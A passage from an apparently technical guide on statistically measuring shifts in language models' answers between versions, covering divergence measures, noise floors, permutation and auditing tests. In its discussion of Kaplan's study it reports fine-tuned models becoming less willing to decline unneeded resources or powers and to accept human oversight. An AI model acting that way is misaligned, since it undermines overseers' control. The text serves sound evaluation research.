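D and E are equally far from A when the steps are equal. E is further away under the first alternative, and D is further away under the second. Widening the last gap lowers D's value in brackets from 0.067 to 0.050 because it lengthens the whole scale, even though none of D's answers crossed that gap.

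B's and C's differences are both at least as large as D's at every gap, so neither B nor C can be closer to A than D is, whatever the spacing. The other rankings depend on the spacing. For example, E would overtake C if "always" were more than three steps from "sometimes".

Equal spacing between adjacent answers is a reasonable default because it is easy to understand and makes results comparable with earlier studies. A tester who prefers a different spacing should choose it before seeing the results. Publishing the cumulative differences lets readers apply their own spacing.

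### Answers with no place on the scale

"Refused", "don't know" and "neither" don't belong at the end of a scale, but a program that numbers the options as listed will put them there. Suppose an update makes version A refuse a fifth of the time and otherwise answer as before. If the program codes refusal as 5, it treats refusal as more permissive than "always", and W1 is 0.50 steps, which is more than for B.

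Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by leaving out "Refused" when calculating W1. If the last remaining option was a hedge, such as "Neither" or "About the same", they gave it the mean position of the other options. For example, "Very good" was 1, "Very bad" was 2, and "Neither good nor bad" was 1.5.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* also removed "Don't know" and "No answer" from the survey data. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used W1 in the same way as Santurkar and colleagues, but added the Jensen–Shannon distance, in which "Refused" counts as an ordinary category.

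Leaving refusals out of W1 is the best choice, provided the refusal rates appear next to it. In the example above, W1 would then be zero. The tester could instead assign a distance between refusal and each answer, but any value would be arbitrary, since refusal is no closer to "never" than to "always".

The rule for hedges is less convincing. "Neither good nor bad" can be a real middle position, but "not sure", which Pew offered on a question about what is acceptable, usually isn't. The rule also makes a shift toward hedging look very small. Suppose the e-mail question had a fifth option, "it depends", placed at 2.5, and an update moved 20% of A's answers there from "rarely" and "sometimes". TV would be 0.20, but W1 would be only 0.10 steps, half the value for D. A tester checking whether a model has become more evasive should leave such answers off the scale and report their share separately.

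### Questions whose answers have no order

If the answers have no natural order, W1 depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose a question asks which of four causes most deserves public money, and a fifth of the answers move from health to schools. W1 is 0.20 steps if the list runs health, schools, defence, parks, and 0.40 steps if it is alphabetical (defence, health, parks, schools), while TV is 0.20 for both lists.

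Santurkar and colleagues used W1 for all their questions, but *Effects of Answer Format Variation* estimates that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA are clearly ordered. That figure may be too low, because the paper classifies a set as only weakly ordered even though its answers run from fewer women than men, through about equal numbers, to more women than men. Still, W1 is unsuitable for purely categorical answer sets, so the tester should decide which questions have ordered answers before computing anything.

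To deal with the uncertainty, *Effects of Answer Format Variation* also reports the average of normalised W1 and the Jensen–Shannon distance. The two measures have equal weights, but the Jensen–Shannon part made up about two-thirds of the total for the study's free-text answers. In the e-mail example, this average is 0.19 for B, 0.13 for D and 0.20 for E. E is slightly further from A than B is, even though E's W1 is half as large. Reporting the two measures separately would show why.

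It is better still to match the measure to the type of question, as Williams and colleagues did with TV and W1. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used W1 for ordered OpinionQA questions and the Jensen–Shannon distance for the unordered response options in PRISM, a data set of conversations between people and language models. The study tested reward models, which score replies during the training of other models, and converted the scores for each question's options into probabilities.

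Yang divided each distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. W1 scores still can't be compared with Jensen–Shannon scores. For example, A and B would score 0.87 with W1 and 0.75 with the Jensen–Shannon distance.

### Scales with different numbers of options

Without normalisation, W1 can reach 9 on a ten-point question but only 1 on a two-point question, so long scales would tend to dominate an average. Dividing by the length of the scale gives every question the same theoretical range, but it also makes each step count for less on longer scales. If a fifth of the answers move one step, the normalised W1 is 0.20 with two options, 0.067 with four and 0.022 with ten.

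Normalising W1 by scale length is appropriate if all the scales cover the same range of opinion, because a step on a ten-point scale is then a smaller change of view than a step on a shorter one. But some scales cover a narrower range than others. One Pew question about happiness offers only "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", which covers less than a scale from completely unhappy to completely happy. Testers should therefore keep W1 in steps when they discuss a single question and normalise it only to combine or compare questions.

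The length of the scale is the distance between its two furthest positions, which isn't always the number of options minus one. Santurkar and colleagues divided by the number of options minus one, not counting refusal as an option. For the question with positions 1, 2 and 1.5, that means dividing by 2 although no two answers are more than 1 apart, so the normalised distance can't exceed 0.5. With four ordered options and a "neither" in the middle, they would divide by 4 instead of 3, which makes the result a quarter too small. Williams and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest positions.

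Even when W1 is divided by the correct scale length, it can equal 1 only if one version always gives the lowest answer and the other always gives the highest. The furthest any version can be from A is 1.5 steps, or 0.50 after normalisation, which happens when it always answers "never" or always answers "always". The maximum normalised W1 is therefore lower for a question on which the reference version gives balanced answers than for one on which it always gives the same extreme answer.

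*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives reference points for judging whether a Wasserstein distance is large or small. It compared models' predictions with the survey answers of 22 groups of Americans. On OpinionQA, a uniform distribution had an average distance of 0.178 from the real answers. Meta's Llama-3-70B scored between 0.138 and 0.209, depending on the prompt, and 0.094 after fine-tuning on other surveys. One prompt did worse than the uniform distribution, so the uniform result is not a maximum, although Suh and colleagues call it an upper bound.

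Uniform random choice can also serve as a baseline for comparing versions. The W1 distance from A is 0.30 steps for random choice and 0.40 steps for B, so by this measure the update moved the answers further than replacing the model with random choice would have. TV gives the opposite order, with 0.30 for random choice and 0.20 for B, because random choice changes more answers but moves each of them only one step.

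Williams and colleagues combined normalised W1 for ordered questions with TV for unordered ones. This puts all the values between 0 and 1 but does not weight the two types of question equally. Normalised W1 can never exceed TV, and the two are always equal only when there are two options. Suppose a fifth of the answers changed on each of their 193 questions, and the changed answers moved one step on the 175 ordered questions, all with four options. The 18 unordered questions would then contribute 24% of the average, despite being only 9% of the questions. Separate averages for ordered and unordered questions avoid this imbalance.

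## Separating real change from sampling noise

If a tester asks version A the e-mail question 50 times, and then another 50 times, the two sets of counts will match only about once in 600 attempts, given A's probabilities. Any difference in the counts makes the divergence positive, so an unchanged model nearly always appears to have changed a little. Before interpreting a divergence between two versions, the tester needs to know how large a divergence to expect from chance alone with that many replies.

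### How much divergence chance produces

Suppose an unchanged model gives k different answers, and the tester takes two samples of n replies each. On average, the measured values are approximately:

- JS = (k − 1)/(4n) in natural logarithms, or 1.44 times that in bits;
- TV = the sum over all answers of √(p(1 − p)/(πn)), where p is the answer's probability;
- W1 in steps = the sum over all gaps in the scale of 2√(F(1 − F)/(πn)), where F is the cumulative probability at that gap.

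The table applies these formulas to version A. The last column gives the chance that KL from the first sample to the second is infinite.

| Replies in each sample | JS (bits) | TV | W1 (steps) | KL infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 0.056 | Almost never |

The true values for A and B are 0.062 bits for JS, 0.20 for TV and 0.40 steps for W1. With five replies, an unchanged model therefore appears further from itself on every measure than B actually is from A. Collecting 100 times as many replies divides the chance level by 100 for JS, but only by 10 for TV and W1.

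KL is often infinite with five replies because an answer with a 10% probability has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of them.

The formulas become unreliable when the expected count for any answer is below about five, which for A means fewer than 50 replies. The exact averages for five replies are 0.24 bits, 0.37, and 0.51 steps, so the first row of the table is only roughly right. With five replies and 20 categories, the JS formula gives 1.37 bits, although JS cannot exceed 1. The value of k should be the number of categories the model actually uses. If a scheme has seven categories and the model uses four, setting k to 7 doubles the estimate.

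The chance level of TV also depends on how evenly the answers to a question are spread. A model that gives one answer 97% of the time and three others 1% each has a chance level of about 0.04 with 50 replies, compared with 0.13 for A. A single cut-off for all questions would therefore flag too many questions with evenly spread answers and miss changes on those where one answer dominates.

### Null comparisons

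A *null comparison* compares two independent samples from the same version. The true divergence is zero, so any divergence the tester measures is noise. The *noise floor* is the typical divergence measured in null comparisons. Chen and colleagues did something similar with single answers when they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice.

The average JS of null comparisons is not a suitable cut-off, because about half of them come close to or exceed it. With 50 replies from A, the average is 0.022 bits, but one null comparison in twenty exceeds 0.056. The true JS between A and B is 0.062, only just above that 0.056 threshold.

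The formulas assume that all replies are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A null comparison doesn't need this assumption, because its replies pass through the same servers, settings and coder as those in the real comparison. The tester should therefore collect the second sample under conditions that differ as much as those of the two versions do. If the versions' replies come from different days or servers, two samples taken minutes apart on one server will understate the noise. Kaplan found that results from the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between rented servers. Most of the largest gap disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so part of it may have come from how the coder handled unclear answers.

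A single null comparison gives only one value per question, which isn't enough to set a cut-off for that question. Repeating the comparison dozens of times would mean collecting many more replies, but the tester can get a similar result by reshuffling the replies already collected.

### The permutation test

If an update changed nothing, it makes no difference which version wrote which reply. The *permutation test* uses this fact in four steps:

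1. Compute the divergence between the two versions' replies.
2. Put all the replies in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the divergence between these groups, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Count how often a shuffled divergence is at least as large as the original one. This share is the *p-value*.

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as *statistically significant*. An unchanged model produces such a value at most 5% of the time. The test works with any of the four measures and remains valid in small samples, where the formulas fail. It also accounts for how spread out the answers are, because it uses the actual replies to that question.

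In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe an alternative to shuffling: the tester draws many pairs of samples from the reference version and computes the divergence for each pair. They note that shuffling needs fewer replies but may detect fewer real changes. Drawing fresh pairs is practical for a developer who runs the model on local hardware, while shuffling suits anyone who pays for each reply.

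With five replies per version to a yes-or-no question, no TV below 0.80 can be significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose one version says "yes" all five times and the other says it once, which gives a TV of 0.80. Of the 252 ways to split the ten replies into two groups of five, 12 give a difference at least this large, so the p-value is 0.048. If the second version had said "yes" twice, the p-value would be well above 0.05.

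The tester should shuffle replies only with others collected the same way. For example, if half of the replies came from a reversed list of options, the tester should shuffle the forward and reversed replies separately, so that each group keeps the same mix of orders. The test also can't separate the effect of a new version from the effect of a new server. If the old version ran on one server and the new version on another, either change could produce a significant result. The tester can measure the servers' effect only with a null comparison, which runs the same version on both.

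### The likelihood-ratio test

JS can also be tested without shuffling, using the *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how well a single shared distribution fits both samples with how well two separate distributions fit them. When both samples have n replies, the test statistic is 4n times the JS computed with natural logarithms. If nothing has changed, the statistic approximately follows a *chi-square distribution* with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an average of k − 1. Dividing that average by 4n gives the chance level of JS stated earlier.

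Suppose A and B each give 50 replies, and the samples match the true probabilities exactly. JS is 0.0432 in natural logarithms, so the statistic is 4 × 50 × 0.0432 = 8.6. With four possible answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 7.8, so the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.035.

Because real samples won't match the true probabilities exactly, the statistic for A and B would fall below the threshold in about three attempts out of ten. A test's *power* is the share of attempts in which it detects a real change, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The table gives the approximate number of replies needed.

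| Compared with A | TV | Statistic with 50 replies | Above 7.8? | Replies per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 0.20 | 8.6 | Yes | 65 |
| D | 0.20 | 5.4 | No | 100 |
| E | 0.20 | 15.0 | Yes | 35 |

One case can require almost three times as many replies as another with the same total variation (TV) distance, because Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence gives extra weight to answers that disappear, as in E.

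The chi-square curve, like the formula for JS, is an approximation that needs about five expected replies per answer. For small samples or rare answers, the tester should use the permutation test. A category that neither version used adds nothing to the statistic, so the tester should leave it out of k.

### Correcting the bias

Sampling noise also inflates the measured divergence when there is a real change. With 50 replies each, the JS measured between A and B averages 0.084 bits, which is the true 0.062 plus the chance level of 0.022. Subtracting the chance level gives an estimate that is right on average.

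Some corrected values will be negative. The tester should keep them when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zero would put the bias back. A negative value on a single question means the two samples were more alike than two samples from one version usually are. The correction doesn't reduce the scatter, so a corrected value above zero is not by itself evidence of change. The likelihood-ratio test uses the uncorrected JS, because the test's threshold already allows for chance.

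Subtraction doesn't work for TV. With 50 replies, the measured TV between A and B averages 0.26, and subtracting the chance level of 0.13 leaves about 0.14, well below the true 0.20. Subtraction overcorrects because noise adds most to answers whose shares haven't changed, where any deviation counts as a difference. When a share has risen by 0.20, chance is as likely to make the rise look smaller as larger, so the noise mostly cancels. W1 has the same problem. For both measures, it is better to collect more replies and report the null comparison next to the result.

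### Intervals from resampling

Testers often use *bootstrapping* to estimate how uncertain a result is. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with repeats allowed, recompute the result, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results gives a 95% confidence interval.

Resampling the replies to a single question gives misleading intervals for a divergence. If two samples of 50 replies have identical counts, the measured JS is zero. But each resampling adds noise, so the resampled values average about 0.022 bits and nearly all of them are above zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that the model changed, because an unchanged model would produce one too.

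For an average over many questions, the tester should resample whole questions, keeping each one's replies together. Replies to the same question tend to be correlated, especially if the question comes in several wordings, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, the similarity between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three, which would make a correct interval up to 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence. Kaplan also points out that an evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent units, however many replies it collects.

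Resampling questions doesn't remove the bias in an average divergence. If a tester asked an unchanged model 500 questions like the e-mail question, each five times per sample, the average TV would be about 0.37. Adding another 500 questions would make that average more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to zero. Reducing the bias requires more replies per question.

One solution is to sample the reference version twice and the new version once, with the same number of replies each time. For each question, the tester measures the divergence between the new version's sample and one of the reference samples, then subtracts the divergence between the two reference samples. If nothing has changed, these differences average zero, so the tester can resample the questions to get an interval for the average difference and check whether it includes zero. This requires 50% more replies than sampling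 each version once.

Pooling replies before computing the divergence also reduces the noise. Bhatia and colleagues combined 50 questions per topic, which gave them 250 replies for each topic. With shares like A's, the chance level of TV for a whole topic would be at most about 0.06. However, opposite changes on two questions within a topic cancel out when the replies are pooled.

### False alarms over 500 questions

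Testing each of 500 questions at the 5% level produces about 25 false alarms if the model hasn't changed. If the questions are independent, the number will usually be between 16 and 35, so 30 significant results are not evidence of change. If 60 questions are significant, some of them probably reflect real changes, but the count doesn't identify which ones.

The strictest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A question then passes only if its p-value is below 0.0001, which raises the likelihood-ratio threshold for four answers from 7.8 to 21.1. If the samples matched the true probabilities exactly, A and B would need about 122 replies each to pass, compared with 46 when only one question is tested. A permutation test would need at least 10,000 shuffles per question, because fewer can't produce a p-value that small.

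The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is usually more practical for a survey. The tester sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each one's position in the list by 0.05/500, and finds the last p-value that is no larger than its product. The tester then flags every question up to that position as changed. If the questions are independent, no more than 5% of the flagged questions will be false alarms on average. This suits a tester who can tolerate a few mistakes and will read the replies behind each flagged question anyway.

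A tester who only wants to know whether anything changed can add up the likelihood-ratio statistics of all the questions. The total can reveal many small changes that are undetectable one by one. However, small errors in the chi-square approximation also add up. With 50 replies to each of 500 questions like the e-mail question, the approximation gives an average total of 1,500 for an unchanged model and a threshold of 1,591. The actual average is about 1,560, so more than a quarter of comparisons, rather than one in twenty, would give a false alarm. Shuffling the replies to each question between the two versions and recomputing the total avoids this error.

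### Kaplan's calibrated measurement

Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models is a good example of a measurement with known precision. To check repeatability, Kaplan had every configuration answer every question in two independent samples. To check the method against known quantities, Kaplan used models fine-tuned on known shares of harmful advice.

In 40 null comparisons on the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval gave a false alarm by excluding zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. There was 1 false alarm in 40 on questions about accepting human oversight and none on harmful requests. Forty comparisons are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, since 2 false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from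 about 1% to 17%, but they are enough to rule out a badly miscalibrated method.

Kaplan also reports the smallest shift the method would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). For the 30 self-interest questions, this minimum ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points in comparisons that found little or no change.

| Model | Usual share declining unneeded resources or powers | Smallest detectable shift |
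|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | About 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase | About 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 points |

Small shifts are easier to detect when a model nearly always behaves the same way, because its answers vary less, though Kaplan notes that improvements on 95% are barely measurable. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point shift in the two noisier cases would take between 50 and 140 questions. The harmful-request test had 35 questions, each in one wording, and could detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points.

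Detecting changes in rare behaviour requires much larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A tester checking for occasional endorsements of violence, for example, can't rely on 50 or 100 replies per version.

Kaplan scored the same replies twice to separate the coder's noise from the models'. The coder contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' randomness contributed at least 73%. Kaplan concludes that asking more questions would improve precision far more than using a better coder. That conclusion applies only to the coder's random errors, not its consistent ones.

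When Kaplan found no shift, the study reports how large a shift it could have missed. With reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval for the model trained on 75% harmful advice lay within 3 points of zero. The interval for Llama trained on correct advice, compared with the unmodified model, reached 8.6 points. Neither result was statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that the behaviour stayed nearly the same.

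Kaplan measured the change in the share of aligned answers, which is a signed rate and not a divergence. Most of the method also works for divergences: repeated samples from each version, resampling by question, a stated smallest detectable change, and an upper limit when no change is detected. The exception is the comparison with zero. In a null comparison, a signed change averages about zero because it is as likely to be negative as positive, but TV discards the sign. Kaplan's null comparisons would typically give a TV of about 0.03 for the pooled answers. Testers who use divergences therefore have to compare the result with the noise floor, and should find the smallest detectable change by simulating updates of known size, such as B to E, with the planned number of replies.

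Kaplan also fine-tuned some models twice on the same data with different random starting points, and the results agreed within their intervals. This checks for noise introduced by training. Repeated replies can show that two versions differ, but repeated training is needed to show that the training data caused the difference rather than the random starting point.

### When every difference is significant

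A significance test checks only whether the true divergence is exactly zero, which it almost never is after an update. The likelihood-ratio statistic grows in proportion to the number of replies, so any real difference, however small, becomes significant with enough of them. Suppose an update moves 1% of A's answers from "always" to "never". Users would see the same change however many replies were sampled, but it would be undetectable with 50 replies per version and significant in 80% of attempts with about 11,000.

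Letter probabilities can reveal even a change of a fraction of a percentage point. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that hosted models return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, partly because providers process requests in batches. Testers should therefore measure the probabilities several times for each version.

It is more useful to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then test whether the true change exceeds that limit. For one answer, an ordinary confidence interval is enough. Suppose the tester decides that a rise of more than 10 points in the share of "always" replies would matter. If the share rises from 10% to 30% with 50 replies per version, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 5 to 35 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 200 replies per version, the interval would run from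 about 12 to 28 points, which is above the limit. Total variation distance is at least as large as the change in any single answer's share, so the same result would show that it exceeds 0.10.

### A test with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether the distance between two model versions exceeds a chosen tolerance, ε. The tester can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm.

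The method needs a program that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The evidence takes the form of an imaginary gambler's money, which starts at 1:

1. Both versions answer the same prompt, and the program scores the two replies.
2. A small neural network converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Richter and colleagues train it on earlier prompts to give the old version's scores higher numbers than the new version's.
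3. The software subtracts the new version's number from the old version's, adds 1, divides by e^ε, and multiplies the gambler's money by the result.
4. If the money reaches 20, the test concludes that the distance exceeds the tolerance. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores too, and the next prompt follows.

If the true distance is within the tolerance, the network's average gain is at most ε per prompt. Dividing by e^ε cancels that gain, so the bet is fair at best. The chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many prompts are used, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%.

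The table shows the effect of the tolerance in a simplified case where the old version's number is always 0.10 higher than the new version's.

| Tolerance ε | Money multiplied at each prompt by | Prompts needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 1.046 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | Never |

Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, and the network starts out untrained, so the test usually needs more data than this. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models and compared each original with versions from ten stages of the removal. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed Llama 3 versions almost 80% of the time. When they compared the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

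They also repeated an ordinary test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts. Its false-alarm rate reached 8.3% for two of the three models, while the betting method's rate was 4.2% for one model and zero for the others. With 24 runs per model, 8.3% is only two false alarms, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. The betting method's mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason to prefer it.

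To choose a tolerance for toxicity, Richter and colleagues measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed only sampling settings such as the temperature. This gave an ε of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and at low tolerances the test flagged all five resulting models. As they raised the tolerance towards each model's estimated distance from the original, the test flagged the models less often, as it should. The most toxic of the five, trained on code description, stereotype detection and rewording sentences, was more toxic than a model trained specifically to refuse less, so the purpose of an update does not reliably predict its side effects.

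Their translation experiments show how much the test's result depends on the tolerance, ε, which they set to the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without examples in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ε was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the examples made a much larger difference, so ε was 0.0604. Because this tolerance was so wide, the test found no excessive difference from a larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though Aya's average translation score was 0.123 and Llama's was 0.079.

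The distance in this test is also hard to interpret. It is the largest average difference the network can produce between the two versions' scores. Because the network's numbers lie between −½ and ½, the distance can't exceed the TV between the scores, but it has no fixed relation to JS or W1. The estimates kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data, up to the full set of toxicity prompts, so a tolerance based on a small sample isn't comparable to one based on a large sample. They suggest a more powerful network might help.

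The test can also miss changes in answers to value questions, because it compares the scores of all prompts together. If a new version becomes more permissive about employers reading e-mail and equally less permissive about governments reading it, the overall distribution of scores may stay the same. The test would then miss both changes, however many questions the tester asked. A tester can avoid this by running the test separately for each topic and dividing the 5% among the topics. Richter and colleagues propose the same correction for several behaviours, since their method doesn't yet allow a separate tolerance for each.

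### Tests for any change in the model

Some tests are designed to detect every change in a hosted model, whatever its cause. They are useful for checking that a version has stayed the same, but a positive result doesn't show whether the model's values have changed.

Gao and colleagues compared providers' versions of Llama models with Meta's published weights. They asked each service to continue short Wikipedia passages and, for some models, also to write code and follow instructions. Their test compares texts character by character and checks whether texts from the same source match each other more closely than texts from different sources. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services failed the test.

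Providers can cause such differences without retraining a model, commonly through *quantisation*, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory and computing power. In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, a version of the test that compared tokens detected quantisation and hidden text watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, this version also detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages, which are unrelated to code. Detecting a change in a model's text is therefore weak evidence that its opinions have changed.

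Log-probability tracking, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, is even cheaper. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and apply a permutation test to the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In their experiments with small open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They checked 189 hosted services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed the details of a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

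Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) did without them by searching for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so counting the first tokens of a few replies is enough to detect it. They report that this costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output text.

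A tester who needs several days to collect replies from a hosted model can run one of these methods every hour and discard or repeat the collection if the model changes partway through. Between surveys, a detected change is a reason to ask the value questions again, which would be too expensive to do every hour.

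## Summarising change over many questions and checkpoints

Comparing ten checkpoints with a reference version on 500 questions gives 5,000 divergences, which a tester has to reduce to a few figures. Averaging over the questions can hide large changes on a few of them. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can hide a slow change that adds up over many updates.

### Pooling the answers or averaging the divergences

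A tester can summarise several questions in one figure by computing a divergence for each question and averaging the results. The alternative is *pooling*, which means averaging each version's answer distributions across the questions and then computing one divergence between the averages. Pooling only makes sense if the questions share the same answer categories, such as "yes" and "no". The table shows how much the two results can differ.

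| Question | "Yes" in old version | "Yes" in new version | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an employer read staff e-mail? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| May a government read citizens' e-mail? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both, pooled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The mean TV is 0.20, but the pooled TV is zero because the two changes cancel out.

Pooling answers across questions never gives a higher TV than the average of the questions' separate TVs, and it can give a lower one. If the share of one answer changes by d₁ on the first question and d₂ on the second, its pooled share changes by (d₁ + d₂)/2. The size of this change is never more than the average size of the two separate changes, and it is less whenever one is a rise and the other a fall. Adding up over all answers gives the same result for TV.

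KL, JS and W1 follow the same rule. For KL and JS, this is another case of the data-processing inequality, because pooling discards the record of which question each reply answered. The Jensen–Shannon distance is an exception. Suppose two versions always answer A to one question, but on another the first always answers B and the second always answers C. The distances are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.50, but the pooled distance is √0.50 ≈ 0.71. A tester who wants the distance should average the divergences before taking the square root.

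Bhatia and colleagues pool the 50 questions on each topic before comparing checkpoints. Pooling lowers the noise floor to about a sixth but hides opposite changes within a topic. One of their topics is "progressive economic and social policies", so a model that came to favour higher taxes more and rent control less could appear unchanged.

A large pooled change is therefore good evidence that a model's answers changed, but a small one is weak evidence that they didn't. With SimPO, one of the three training methods Bhatia and colleagues tested, support for climate action rose by 0.27, while neutral answers fell by 0.24 and opposition fell by 0.03. The pooled TV is 0.27, and the true mean over the individual questions can't be lower. Their conclusion that training on standard preference data changes a model's values very little describes this result poorly, even if it fits most of the others.

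When pooling results, the tester should average the questions' shares rather than add up all the replies. Suppose a model supports one policy in 90% of replies and another in 10%, so its average support is 50%. An update then makes it refuse the first question 80% of the time, without changing the opinions it gives when it does answer. If each question is asked 100 times, the first now yields 20 usable replies and the second still yields 100. Adding them up gives 28 supportive replies out of 120, or 23%. The apparent fall of 27 points comes entirely from the change in how much each question counts.

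### When the average stays flat

If ten questions out of 500 each change by a TV of 0.50 and the rest stay the same, the mean TV is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if every question changes by 0.01. Users would probably never notice the second case, but in the first the model may have reversed its position on ten subjects.

Kaplan came across this problem in a preliminary run of Qwen3.5-9B on 47 questions, each in six wordings, covering seven kinds of behaviour. After fine-tuning on medical advice that was all harmful, the model's overall share of aligned answers changed by only −2.6 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the share of answers that turned down unneeded resources or powers fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

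If the seven behaviours had equal weight, those two falls would have lowered the overall score by about 5 points. The other five must then have risen slightly on average, perhaps by chance. The overall score stayed flat partly because it included behaviours that barely changed and partly because rises offset falls. Averaging divergences instead would prevent the offsetting, because divergences are never negative, but it would still dilute the two large changes.

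Reports should give some measure of the spread alongside the average. For most purposes, it is enough to give the median, the 90th percentile and the share of questions whose change exceeds a chosen limit, together with both answer distributions for the questions that changed most. Vasilyev's study of chatbots' policy judgments gives the median and quartiles for each model. After 25 days, the median change was somewhat below the mean because a minority of items changed much more than the rest.

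Sampling noise widens the spread too. With 50 replies per sample and answers like version A's, the largest JS among 500 null comparisons is typically about 0.11 bits, nearly twice the true JS between A and B. The tester should therefore report the same percentiles for null comparisons.

The largest measured changes also tend to be exaggerated, because a question is more likely to top the list if chance inflated its result. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had changed most and ran the comparison again. On the new questions, the tendency to decline unneeded resources fell by about 12 points instead of 18, and the tendency to accept oversight fell by about 3 points instead of 16. The 3-point fall is too small to distinguish reliably from noise. The new wording may explain part of the difference, but picking out the largest changes would also produce some shrinkage on a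 retest. A tester who finds 20 striking changes should put those 20 questions to both versions again and report the second set of results.

### Choosing and weighting the questions

Mean TV depends on which questions the survey includes. Suppose an update changes the answers to every privacy question by a TV of 0.30 and leaves all other answers unchanged. A survey with 20 privacy questions out of 100 gives a mean of 0.06, while one with 60 out of 100 gives 0.18. Mean TVs from different surveys therefore aren't comparable.

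Giving each topic equal weight prevents a topic from dominating the average only because it was easy to write questions about. Bhatia and colleagues did this by drawing equally from every topic. However, they kept only half of the 22 clusters of questions they found, so an average over their topics covers contested subjects rather than everything people asked about. A company that cares mainly about its own users could instead weight topics by how often users raise them. Rare but serious subjects would then get very little weight, so they need a separate figure.

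The tester should average the results for different wordings of the same question before computing the overall mean. Otherwise, a question with six wordings will count six times as much as a question with one. The tester should fix the list of questions and their weights before seeing any results, then recompute the mean with each topic left out in turn. If the mean depends heavily on a single topic, the tester should report that topic's figure separately.

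### A fixed reference or the previous version

A tester with a series of checkpoints can compare each one with the same reference version or with the checkpoint before it. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), a paper on how data change over time, names the two corresponding quantities. The *magnitude* of a change is the distance between its start and end, and its *path length* is the sum of all the small changes along the way.

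Suppose each of ten updates moves 2% of version A's answers from "rarely" to "always". Each new version has a TV of 0.02 from the previous one, but the tenth, version B, has a TV of 0.20 from A. If every second update instead reversed the one before it, the tenth version would have a TV of 0 from A. Ten steps of 0.02 can therefore add up to anything between 0 and 0.20. A developer who approves any update with a TV below 0.05 from the previous version would approve all ten in both cases.

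Small steps are also much harder to detect. Detecting a rise in "always" from 10% to 12% with 80% power takes about 3,800 replies per version, whereas about 65 are enough to distinguish A from B. A fixed reference is therefore better for the main result.

How well the small steps predict the total also depends on the measure. The table covers the ten steps from A to B.

| Measure | Sum of the ten steps | A compared directly with B |
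|---|---|---|
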